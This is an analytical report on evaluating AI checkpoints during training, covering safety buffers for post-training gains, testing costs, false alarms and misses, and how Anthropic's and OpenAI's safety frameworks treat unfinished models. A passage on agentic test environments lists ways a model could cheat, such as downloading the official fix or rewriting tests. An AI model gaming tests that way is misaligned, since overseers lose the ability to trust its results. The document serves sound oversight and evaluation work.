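Techniques keep improving, so g grows with the time it must cover. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos estimated how fast g grows for a fixed base model. They started from Davidson and colleagues' figures, added more techniques, and reduced the gains that applied only to certain tasks.

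Gains from several techniques don't simply multiply, since two ways of searching the web add little more than one. Lifland and colleagues sorted the techniques into five groups and combined the groups with the formula

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13,

where C₀ is the gain from the most useful group, C₁ the gain from the next one, and so on. For late 2023, their estimates were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among several answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula turns these into a total of about 45,000, while plain multiplication would give more than 800 million. Either figure is far too large for a usable buffer. A tester therefore has to apply most of the known techniques before the test, so that g only has to cover new ones.

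The total grew by about one order of magnitude a year, or 0.6 to 1.6 orders with other plausible exponents. The table adds this growth to a fourfold testing interval, assuming perfect elicitation. Each column shows the buffer needed for a different length of time in which later techniques could improve.

| Growth in total gain | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 orders of magnitude a year | 5.6 | 8 | 16 |
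| 1 order of magnitude a year | 7.1 | 13 | 40 |
| 1.6 orders of magnitude a year | 10 | 25 | 159 |

A sixfold buffer would be enough for three months only at the lowest rate. As with Anthropic's interval, some of these gains may already be included in the factor of four. If so, the buffer needed is smaller than the table shows.

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take their estimate too seriously. The exponents and many of the gains were educated guesses, and the growth rate includes the effect of spending more compute on each task. They also expected diminishing returns, since no technique could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

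Their forecast predates reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 later in 2024. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) that the older GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three sets of hard science and mathematics questions. With r = 4 and e = 1, a buffer would have had to be 40 to cover that gain.

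Reasoning training can also use much more compute than earlier techniques. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, DeepSeek used about 20% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pre-training the base. Lifland and colleagues counted only techniques that cost up to 10% as much as the original training, and Anthropic's 2023 threshold set the limit at 1%. Both limits would have excluded R1's reasoning training, yet it cost only about a million dollars. A thief with enough money and skill could afford that, so a percentage limit may exclude techniques that a real attacker could use.

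The tenfold estimate describes early reasoning models and may be too low for later ones. It also covers only short questions with definite answers, so it is weak evidence about long tasks with tools. Post-training has also become a larger part of development. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A testing schedule based on raw training compute could have treated GPT-5 as less advanced than GPT-4.5.

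### The same sum in time

A developer can avoid converting scores into compute by measuring how fast models improve on the test itself. METR's time horizon is one such measure. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every d months, then in t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months. In 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. The table shows growth under these estimates and under an even faster trend.

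| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at tasks that take a person eight hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. With tests every three months, the trigger can be no higher than about 4.8 hours. With tests every six months, it has to drop to 2.8 hours. If the developer tests every three months but also needs six months to build safeguards, and doesn't want to pause in the meantime, the trigger has to be 1.7 hours.

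The trend comes from successive finished models, so it already includes the effects of larger training runs, better post-training and better scaffolds. A developer who uses it shouldn't multiply by g again, but still has to allow for noise and weak elicitation. The factors in this table aren't comparable with those for effective compute, because a model with twice the compute doesn't necessarily have twice the time horizon.

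A buffer based on a steady past trend can still be too small. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. A developer who had planned for six months of growth at the older rate would have allowed for a factor of 1.8, when the newer rate required a factor of 2.8. A single checkpoint can also improve much faster than the trend, such as when a developer adds agent sessions to the training data.

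METR's protocol uses a related score, calculated from success rates on tasks grouped into levels by length. Tasks at each level are about four times as long as those at the level below. METR adds the average success rates at all levels to get a total L, and the horizon in hours is 4^L / 60. A model that always succeeds at the three lowest levels and never at the others has an L of 3, which gives a horizon of just over an hour.

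A buffer can therefore be stated in levels, each a fourfold increase in task length, or eight months of progress if task length doubles every four months. METR suggested that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold scale-up. It called this bound very conservative and did not yet have a complete method for turning scores into required safeguards. Leading models now handle much longer tasks, so the bound no longer helps with them.

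### How reliable are the conversions?

Small errors in a score become large errors in compute because of how researchers define the conversion between them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a better method as one that reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. To express the improvement as a factor, a researcher has to know how the score rises with compute, but usually has only a few models to estimate this from.

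Davidson and colleagues provide an example. A better way of training a model to check mathematical solutions, with feedback on every step, raised a score by 8 points. A larger model, with about 200 times the compute, had scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points correspond to

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

If the larger model had scored 62%, the same 8 points would have corresponded to a factor of 69. If extra compute doesn't help with a task at all, the factor has no upper limit, no matter how small the actual improvement is.

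Estimates of progress in training methods disagree even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put it at roughly 3 to 4 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it at about 60, though it may not measure the same thing, because it tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level. The difference matters to a developer who has to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. With the same hardware, better methods alone would produce that increase in about 15 months at a rate of 3 times a year, and in about 4 months at a rate of 60.

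These problems weaken the case for stating a buffer only in compute. Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the measure while using it, and recommended that later work look mainly at raw performance. A developer could do this with its own earlier models by fine-tuning an old checkpoint, testing it, and comparing its score with that of the finished version of the same model. The largest difference across several models would be a reasonable starting point for the buffer.

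For the three base models that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned, the largest difference was about 10 points. A trigger 12 points below a 60% threshold would have caught the lightly tuned Nemotron-Super. This method needs no conversion, but it assumes that the next model won't gain much more from post-training than earlier ones did, which would have been wrong when reasoning training arrived.

### False alarms

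With a wide buffer, the trigger will often go off for models that are far from dangerous. If each new model has four times the effective compute of the last, a sixfold buffer sets off the trigger a little more than one generation before the threshold, and a twentyfold buffer about two generations before. A company that had to stop every time would face long delays over harmless models and might be tempted to abandon the buffer.

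The damage done by an early warning depends on what the developer must do in response. METR argues for cautious thresholds because a developer can pause and gather more information. After an early warning, METR would often have the developer delay and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy was similar. If a closer look showed that the buffer had been wider than a factor of six and the model wasn't close to dangerous, the company would write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

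Anthropic also proposed testing in stages, starting with something as simple as a multiple-choice exam and running a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. A developer could use a wide buffer for the simple test and a narrower one for the thorough test, which better elicits the model's abilities. Most false alarms would then lead to another test.

This creates a risk, because the developer writes the test used to override the alarm. METR acknowledges that a company under pressure could design new tests to give the result it wants, and calls for independent experts to examine those tests.

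A developer can also reduce the buffer it needs by testing more often, which lowers r, and by fine-tuning the model properly before each test, which lowers both e and g. Davidson and colleagues add that a company can watch how customers use its model and block risky enhancements, which reduces the need for a buffer as long as the model can be reached only through the company's own interface.

### Gains that differ by task

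A single value of g can't be right for every danger. Davidson and colleagues found that the instruction training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave a gain of more than 3,900 times at following instructions, more than 130 times on some language benchmarks, and none on many others. LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore several courses of action and learn from its failures, gave a gain of more than 10 times on short programming problems. They estimated its gain at about 400 times on questions that require several facts, but from only two data points.

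Reasoning training may be uneven in the same way. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have improved as fast as mathematics and programming. A buffer based on programming scores could be wider than necessary for a test of laboratory advice. It could also be too narrow for a dangerous skill that developers haven't yet trained for, where METR expects more easy gains.

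It makes sense to set a separate buffer for each danger, based on how much later post-training improves performance on similar tasks. Exams might need only a small buffer, and long tasks with tools a much larger one. These estimates will be rough because dangerous tasks are scarce, but they should be better than an average over unrelated benchmarks.

This kind of allowance doesn't work for some long tasks. Davidson and colleagues point out that a compute-equivalent gain has no meaning if a model without tools couldn't do the task at any size. A developer also can't apply a safety factor to a checkpoint that scores zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. The developer has to get a measurable result, by fine-tuning the checkpoint or testing single steps of the task, before deciding how far below the threshold that result needs to be.

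## What does testing during training cost?

A developer can use a smaller safety buffer if it tests more often and fine-tunes each checkpoint before testing it, but this takes computing power, staff and time. Light fine-tuning is relatively cheap, but expert testing and delays to a large training run can cost far more.

### Fine-tuning 23 checkpoints

One pass of the light fine-tuning in *No Second Run* used 6.33 billion tokens, about 0.05% as many as pre-training. With two passes for each of the 13 early checkpoints and one for each of the 10 later ones, the total was

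(13 × 2 + 10) × 6.33 billion ≈ 228 billion tokens,

or 1.9% of pre-training.

A developer could get by with fewer tests. Testing each time the training compute has quadrupled would require only four tests in about the last 98% of a run, after about 1.6%, 6.25%, 25% and 100% of the tokens. Even with two passes each, these tests would use 51 billion tokens, or 0.4% of pre-training. However, running all of the team's fine-tuning with three different random seeds would raise the 1.9% to 5.8%.

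Token counts also understate how much processor time fine-tuning takes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the processor time for every stage of Olmo 3. For the larger model, each SFT token took a little over twice as much processor time as each pre-training token. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar difference for another open model. Its post-training ran at less than 10% of the processors' peak speed, compared with 21% for pre-training, so it took 1.7% as much processor time as pre-training for 0.65% as many calculations. If the same holds for the 23 checkpoints, their fine-tuning took 4% or 5% as much processor time as pre-training.

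### Running the tests

The fine-tuned copies also have to answer the test questions. For a model with N weights, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 6N calculations for each token of ordinary training and 8N for each token that the model writes during RL and then learns from. This implies that writing a token takes about 2N calculations, a third as many as training on one.

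Testing a model on exams during training adds little computation. *No Second Run* tested its final model on AIME 2026 by sampling 32 answers per problem, with up to 262,144 tokens for each answer. The exam has 30 problems, so the test used at most 252 million tokens, or 4% of one fine-tuning pass.

Agentic tests can take much more computation, especially with many attempts. The agent sessions in the same team's training data averaged 91,000 tokens. At that length, one attempt at each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified takes about 46 million tokens, and 256 attempts at each take 11.6 billion, nearly twice as many as a fine-tuning pass. Agentic tests can also be slow. On CyberGym, the team allowed two hours per attempt, so a thousand attempts could take up to 2,000 hours in total, although many can run at once.

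Standard automated tests are affordable by comparison. Testing each of three commercial models on *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark with 37 tasks for agents, cost between $45 and $180. All three were their companies' cheaper models, so testing a large model with long sessions would cost more.

### Why not copy the whole of post-training?

A developer could learn much more about the finished model by giving a checkpoint the full post-training planned for that model. The table shows what this would cost for the larger Olmo 3 model, based on measurements by Morrison and colleagues. It assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour (one processor running for one hour), within the $1.50 to $3 range used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

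| Training | GPU-hours | Compared with pre-training | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light SFT, 6.33 billion tokens (estimated from the SFT below) | about 2,500 | 0.24% | $5,000 |
| One SFT run for the reasoning version, 22.1 billion tokens | 9,015 | 0.9% | $18,000 |
| Preference training | 661 | 0.06% | $1,300 |
| RL for the reasoning version | 95,900 | 9.1% | $192,000 |
| All post-training, including a second SFT run | 114,631 | 10.9% | $229,000 |
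| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | 100% | $2.1 million |

Full post-training takes about 46 times as much processor time as one pass of light SFT. Repeating it for 23 checkpoints would take two and a half times as much processor time as pre-training. All 36 passes of light SFT together would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than a single RL run.

RL takes a lot of processor time mainly because the model has to write its own training material. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the processors that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts. In practice, a token of RL took about 12 times as much processor time as a token of SFT, though by the formula above it should need only a third more computation.

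Repeating post-training on an early checkpoint may not work on the first try. The Olmo 3 team used more than 90% of its processor time for RL on experiments and failed runs. The settings that worked for the final base model might not suit an early checkpoint, and finding new ones would take more processor time.

The compute needed for a faithful copy also depends on how much RL a developer does, which varies widely. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that the released RL run took 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or 1.4%, while SFT took about 17,200. RL's share was about 8% for Olmo 3's reasoning version. For DeepSeek's R1, Epoch AI's estimate works out to about 17% of pre-training and RL combined.

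Current figures for the largest developers are hard to find because, as Denain and Wu note, companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an industry blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. This is a second-hand account of one specialised model, so it's weak support for the post's broader claim that post-training now exceeds pre-training at frontier companies. But some experimental evidence suggests that RL's share of compute will rise with budgets. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a tiny model with 20 million weights rose from 5% to 32% as its total compute budget grew.

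If a developer spends as much on RL as on pre-training, repeating the full RL run on one checkpoint costs as much as another pre-training run. Light SFT stays cheap, but leaves out more of the finished model's training as the amount of planned RL grows. A possible compromise is a shortened RL run on one or two checkpoints.

### Experts, test environments and delay

Staff time is a bigger limit on frequent testing than fine-tuning is. A bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can include automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and further work on elicitation, and it takes longer if the first findings are worrying. If each assessment took two weeks, one team would need 46 weeks to assess 23 checkpoints, but the developer of 801-30B-A3B trained the whole model in three months.

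Testing also needs people with different skills. Most developers keep the assessment team separate from the people building the model, and some add reviewers to check that team's methods. Developers may also hire outside biologists or security experts. The Frontier Model Forum does not say how much any of this costs.

Simulated attacks with groups of novices, called human-uplift trials, are even less suitable for repeated use on checkpoints. The Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release. The results can then help calibrate cheaper tests. For example, if a trial finds that novices benefit only from models above a certain score on laboratory questions, a developer can test later checkpoints with the questions alone.

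Environments for agentic tests take a lot of work to build, but developers can reuse them. Each task needs a working copy of the software, an instruction and an automatic check, and all three have to agree. *No Second Run* describes a check that rejected valid solutions because it required a specific function name that the instruction didn't include. The team used AI agents to find such faults and turned more than 84% of its 260,000 proposed code changes into usable tasks. It accepted a task only if the check failed on the original code and passed on the known solution.

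That approach works for ordinary software because public projects supply the tasks and the solutions. No such source exists for a new kind of cyberattack, so experts may have to build each test environment themselves. They also have to keep looking for ways a model could cheat. The team's list includes downloading the official fix, searching the disk for a solved copy and rewriting the tests.

Pausing training for a test can cost more than any of the fine-tuning. Olmo 3 trained on 1,024 processors, which cost about $49,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. If they stood idle for a two-week assessment, the developer would lose $688,000, which is a third of the cost of pre-training and equals the cost of about 140 light SFT runs. On a cluster of 100,000 processors, the same pause would cost $67 million, plus any sales lost to a late launch.

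Most tests don't require a pause in training, as long as the safety buffer covers what the model learns while they run. If a developer does pause, the processors can do other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, some of which could presumably use the cluster during a pause.

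### False alarms against misses

More testing is worthwhile if it prevents mistakes that cost more than the tests. A false alarm delays a harmless model, while a miss leaves a dangerous one without the safeguards it needs. The expected cost of a testing plan is

cost of tests + (1 − p) × f × F + p × m × M.

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, f is the chance that the plan raises an alarm for a harmless model, and m is the chance that it misses a dangerous one. F and M are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss.

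Suppose that p is 5% and a false alarm costs $10 million in delay. A cheap screen with light SFT and automated tests costs $100,000, catches 90% of dangerous models and raises an alarm for 20% of harmless ones. A full test with experts costs $2 million, catches 95% of dangerous models and raises an alarm for 5% of harmless ones. The developer can also run the full test only when the screen raises an alarm, and act only if the full test raises one too. A cautious version of the screen with a lower trigger catches 99% of dangerous models but raises an alarm for half of the harmless ones.

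The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the two tests make their mistakes independently. The last three columns give the total expected cost for different values of M. All figures except the chance of a miss are in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Tests | False alarms | Chance of a miss | Total if M = 100 | Total if M = 1,000 | Total if M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5.0 | 50 | 500 |
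| Screen only | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 52 |
| Full test only | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 27 |
| Screen, then full test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.73% | 1.4 | 7.9 | 73 |
| Cautious screen, then full test | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.30% | 1.7 | 4.4 | 31 |

If missing a dangerous model costs $100 million, the cheapest plan is the ordinary screen followed by a full test. Most harmless models pass the screen and skip the full test, and the full test clears most of the screen's false alarms. If a miss costs $1 billion, this plan becomes the most expensive of the four that involve testing, because a dangerous model that passes the screen never reaches the full test. With a lower trigger, the screen flags more of these models, and the two-stage plan is cheapest again.

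Above about $2.3 billion, even the cautious screen misses too much, and the developer should give every model the full test. Screening first is better than using the full test alone when it saves more on full tests and false alarms than the expected cost of dangerous models that the screen misses but the full test would catch. A screen for catastrophic risks therefore has to catch nearly every dangerous model, even if it raises many false alarms. Tests of untuned base models would be a terrible screen for agentic abilities because these models often score zero.

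In practice, the screen and the full test are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If both miss the same models, perhaps because the models haven't finished training, adding a screen does less harm than the table suggests, but the full test is also less useful than it looks. A later test may catch a dangerous model that an earlier one missed, which makes the miss less harmful unless someone steals the weights first.

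The Frontier Model Forum also recommends a cheap screen before fuller tests. Developers can run part of a benchmark first, then the rest if the model does well. The Forum adds that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

### Is frequent testing too much to ask?

The Frontier Model Forum argues against running every kind of test on every model. Full simulations of an attack may not be feasible or informative each time, and a model that improves only slightly on one already assessed often needs less attention. The Forum represents the companies that would have to pay for more testing, but its point about simulations is hard to dispute. It doesn't oppose early testing as such, and describes lightweight tests throughout training, whose results some developers have begun to display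 on live dashboards.

*No Second Run* provides the best practical evidence that light fine-tuning is affordable. A newly formed team tested 23 checkpoints during a three-month project. It did so for commercial reasons, because untuned scores could have led it to end training too soon or change a working recipe. A developer that already fine-tunes checkpoints for this purpose can give the same copies to its safety team at little extra cost.

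Research budgets are also large enough to cover such tests. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. Light fine-tuning that cost 5% as much as those runs would have added $25 million, or 0.5% of the research total. For the Olmo 3 models, Morrison and colleagues found that SFT experiments alone took about 278,000 GPU-hours, three times the estimate for fine-tuning 23 checkpoints of the larger model.

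Testing during training would add proportionally more compute for small developers, because a fine-tuning run of fixed size is larger relative to a short pre-training run. But their models are less likely to be near a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip the full assessment for models expected to stay well below the frontier, since the early screening is enough evidence of low risk. This exemption is sound only if the screening can predict what the model will do after post-training.

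## What do developers' safety frameworks say about testing unfinished models?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how often to test a model during training and how much effort to put into each test. The largest developers publish their rules in safety frameworks, which list capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The frameworks are largely voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own at any time. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since 2023.

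The five rules that matter most for an unfinished model cover when tests are due, which version of the model the developer tests, how much elicitation it must do, how large a safety buffer it leaves, and what it does if a trigger is met during a training run. In 2023, Anthropic set numbers for several of these rules, but it has since dropped most of those numbers.

### Anthropic's first rules

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Claude 2, the company's leading model at the time, was at ASL-2. The policy required tests for early signs of ASL-3 every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.

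Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that could do something sufficiently dangerous as it stood, or that someone could bring to that point with further post-training for less than 1% of the total training cost. A checkpoint could therefore fail every test and still be an ASL-3 model that Anthropic had missed, if an outsider could have made it dangerous for 0.5% of the training cost.

In its later change log, Anthropic described this rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation". That is a weaker requirement, because a tester can meet it by spending the whole budget on poor fine-tuning, which would not have been enough under the original definition.

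Anthropic said that results from a mid-run checkpoint might mislead because slow or expensive fine-tuning might still be to come, and because performance might not rise steadily with compute partway through a run. The company fine-tuned checkpoints before testing them, and said it might later adjust the difficulty of the tasks to suit unfinished models. It also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training began, including the chance that the model would reach the next level. These forecasts were for information only.

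The policy also said that if a test had missed something and a deployed model turned out to be able to pass the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the safety buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### What the first year changed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. Its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one subject area, the company hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

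Version 2.0, published at the same time, relaxed the rules. It now required comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It also replaced the 1% limit and the sixfold buffer with general requirements that testers match the effort expected of a real attacker and informally estimate how further training and research would change the results.

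Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods. It had also found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. It still considered a precise figure for the buffer worth pursuing, but thought the science of evaluation was too immature to provide one.

The argument about thoroughness is reasonable, since a hurried test with weak elicitation can miss an ability entirely. But a longer interval between tests needs a wider buffer, and Anthropic lengthened the interval while no longer fixing the buffer's size. Anthropic accepted that it might need numerical predictions in future, but thought the risk was small while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

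Version 2.0 also dropped the list of prescribed tests. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that a fixed test could fail to detect a new danger. The change lets testers adapt a test to a checkpoint, but makes it harder for outsiders to know beforehand what result would count as a warning.

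### Two clocks in version 2.2

Anthropic kept this approach in version 2.2, from May 2025. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing, although the employee responsible for the policy could still order it.

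The policy defined effective compute by how much better a pretrained model performed on relevant tasks. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training, on data such as code and science. This is a fair way to compare base models, but it may miss a large gain from reinforcement learning (RL) on the same base. The six-month rule covered such gains, but it used calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for their size. If a new RL method doubled a model's success rate in one month, the six-month mark would still be five months away.

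In a comprehensive test, Anthropic had to map the main threats, show that the model lacked the skills they required, and forecast how later training might change the results. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get seriously useful help from the model. To do this, it would test versions without safety training and consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts might add.

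At a minimum, the testers would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. This is close to light elicitation fine-tuning, and it should prevent many of the format errors that make base models score zero on agentic tasks. It may not add much extended reasoning, and it can't replace a long RL run that the developer hasn't done yet.

Anthropic no longer specified the size of the required safety margin. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" post-training. These were techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. The margin also had to allow for someone stealing the model and improving it in the months after the test. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

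Two other rules partly made up for the missing number. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The second rule is valuable for an unfinished model because an inconclusive test leads to more protection.

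The policy said that testing and the decision that followed should ideally finish within about a month after a model became notably more capable. A month can be a large part of a training run. Olmo 3's pre-training lasted about 45 days, so if its developer had started a one-month assessment on day 15, the model's training compute would have tripled by the time the result arrived.

### An "earlier checkpoint" that isn't a saved model

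In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considered it enough to look at "an earlier (i.e., less capable) checkpoint" to rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research. "Checkpoint" here means a level of ability, which is being able to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It does not mean weights saved early in a training run, so the clause does not imply that testing such weights could clear the finished model.

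Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do those tasks couldn't do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was the lower of the two thresholds. So if a model failed the easier test, Anthropic could skip the harder one. If a model reached the milestone, Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds and publish an update. By then, it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place.

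The milestone grew out of the 2023 threshold for autonomous replication. With version 2.0, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had originally considered didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching that level would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of an automatic upgrade to those safeguards.

Failing the easier test rules out the harder ability only in the model as tested. Most of the base models that Yu and colleagues ran in an ordinary scaffold would fall far short of the milestone, whatever their finished versions could do. The minimum fine-tuning in version 2.2 would help, but a developer would still have to repeat the test after post-training to rule out the harder ability in the finished model.

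### Pausing by comparison

Version 2.2 also covered the case where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it couldn't protect the weights adequately, it would delete them. It would not train another model as capable as the first until the full security standard was in place.

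To enforce this limit, Anthropic would monitor new models during pre-training and pause a run once the new model's effective compute matched that of the older model that had needed the safeguards. The run could resume once ASL-3 security was in place and Anthropic had established that this security was sufficient for the new model. The safeguards for customer use could wait, since they aren't needed for training.

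This rule avoids much of the trouble with testing checkpoints. The developer only needs to check whether a half-trained model predicts code and scientific text as well as an older model did, not whether it can carry out a cyberattack. But the comparison works only after the developer has found a model over the threshold, so it can't give warning of the first one. The rule also has no buffer for improvements in post-training since the older model, which could make the new model more dangerous than the older one at the same effective compute.

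### Risk Reports in place of triggers

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, dropping the fourfold interval, the minimum fine-tuning and the rule for pausing pre-training. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the covered models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

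Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of a concern about pausing alone, which had little to do with testing. Under the old policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry.

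The 2023 policy already said that in an extreme case, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. This applied if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By 2026, Anthropic was treating ordinary competition as a reason not to make an unconditional promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

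Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it either has a strong argument that the risk is contained or loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other cases.

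Models still in training are largely outside the scope of the Risk Reports, which must cover every publicly deployed model and some models that only staff use. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the reports must cover an internal model if it could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in a previous report. This always includes models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Extra risk from biological weapons could also bring an internal model into scope under version 3.0, but not under version 3.4.

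Suppose Anthropic publishes a report in January, the next is due in July, and a training run produces a dangerous checkpoint in March. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to test the model during the run if effective compute had quadrupled, and to respond to a warning before continuing training. Version 3.4 requires nothing in March. If staff begin using the model in May and Anthropic determines that it poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis.

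The change matters less for some dangers than this example suggests. The tests in the 2023 policy were mainly for deciding when to introduce ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic now has such safeguards in place and promises to maintain or improve them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has sections on unreleased models, the review before internal deployment, and monitoring during training. The company evidently looks at some unfinished or unreleased models without a rule for when to do so. But ASL-3 security was never meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, so a checkpoint that needs stronger protection could still go unnoticed until someone uses it.

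### A threshold that no checkpoint can cross

Anthropic's latest threshold for automated research is also hard to apply to a single model. It is reached if the company's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further.

Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. Anthropic would compare the pace with the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A test score from one checkpoint can't establish that the pace has doubled, although it might contribute to a forecast.

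The company may also notice the acceleration late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an updated stock-market filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't always identified a significant acceleration in model development immediately and might fail to do so in future. Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold, though it hadn't found that any current model had crossed it. It was also considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

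### OpenAI's shorter interval

OpenAI initially promised more frequent tests than Anthropic. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the beta version from December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. It would fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability being tested, and test versions with and without safeguards.

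Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous capability being tested goes further than Anthropic's 2025 minimum, which covered only general skills such as tool use. It makes developers less likely to wrongly conclude that the model is safe, although the examples may teach the model something new, so the test may overstate what it could do before. That error is tolerable for a developer that wants to know what an attacker could achieve with the same data.

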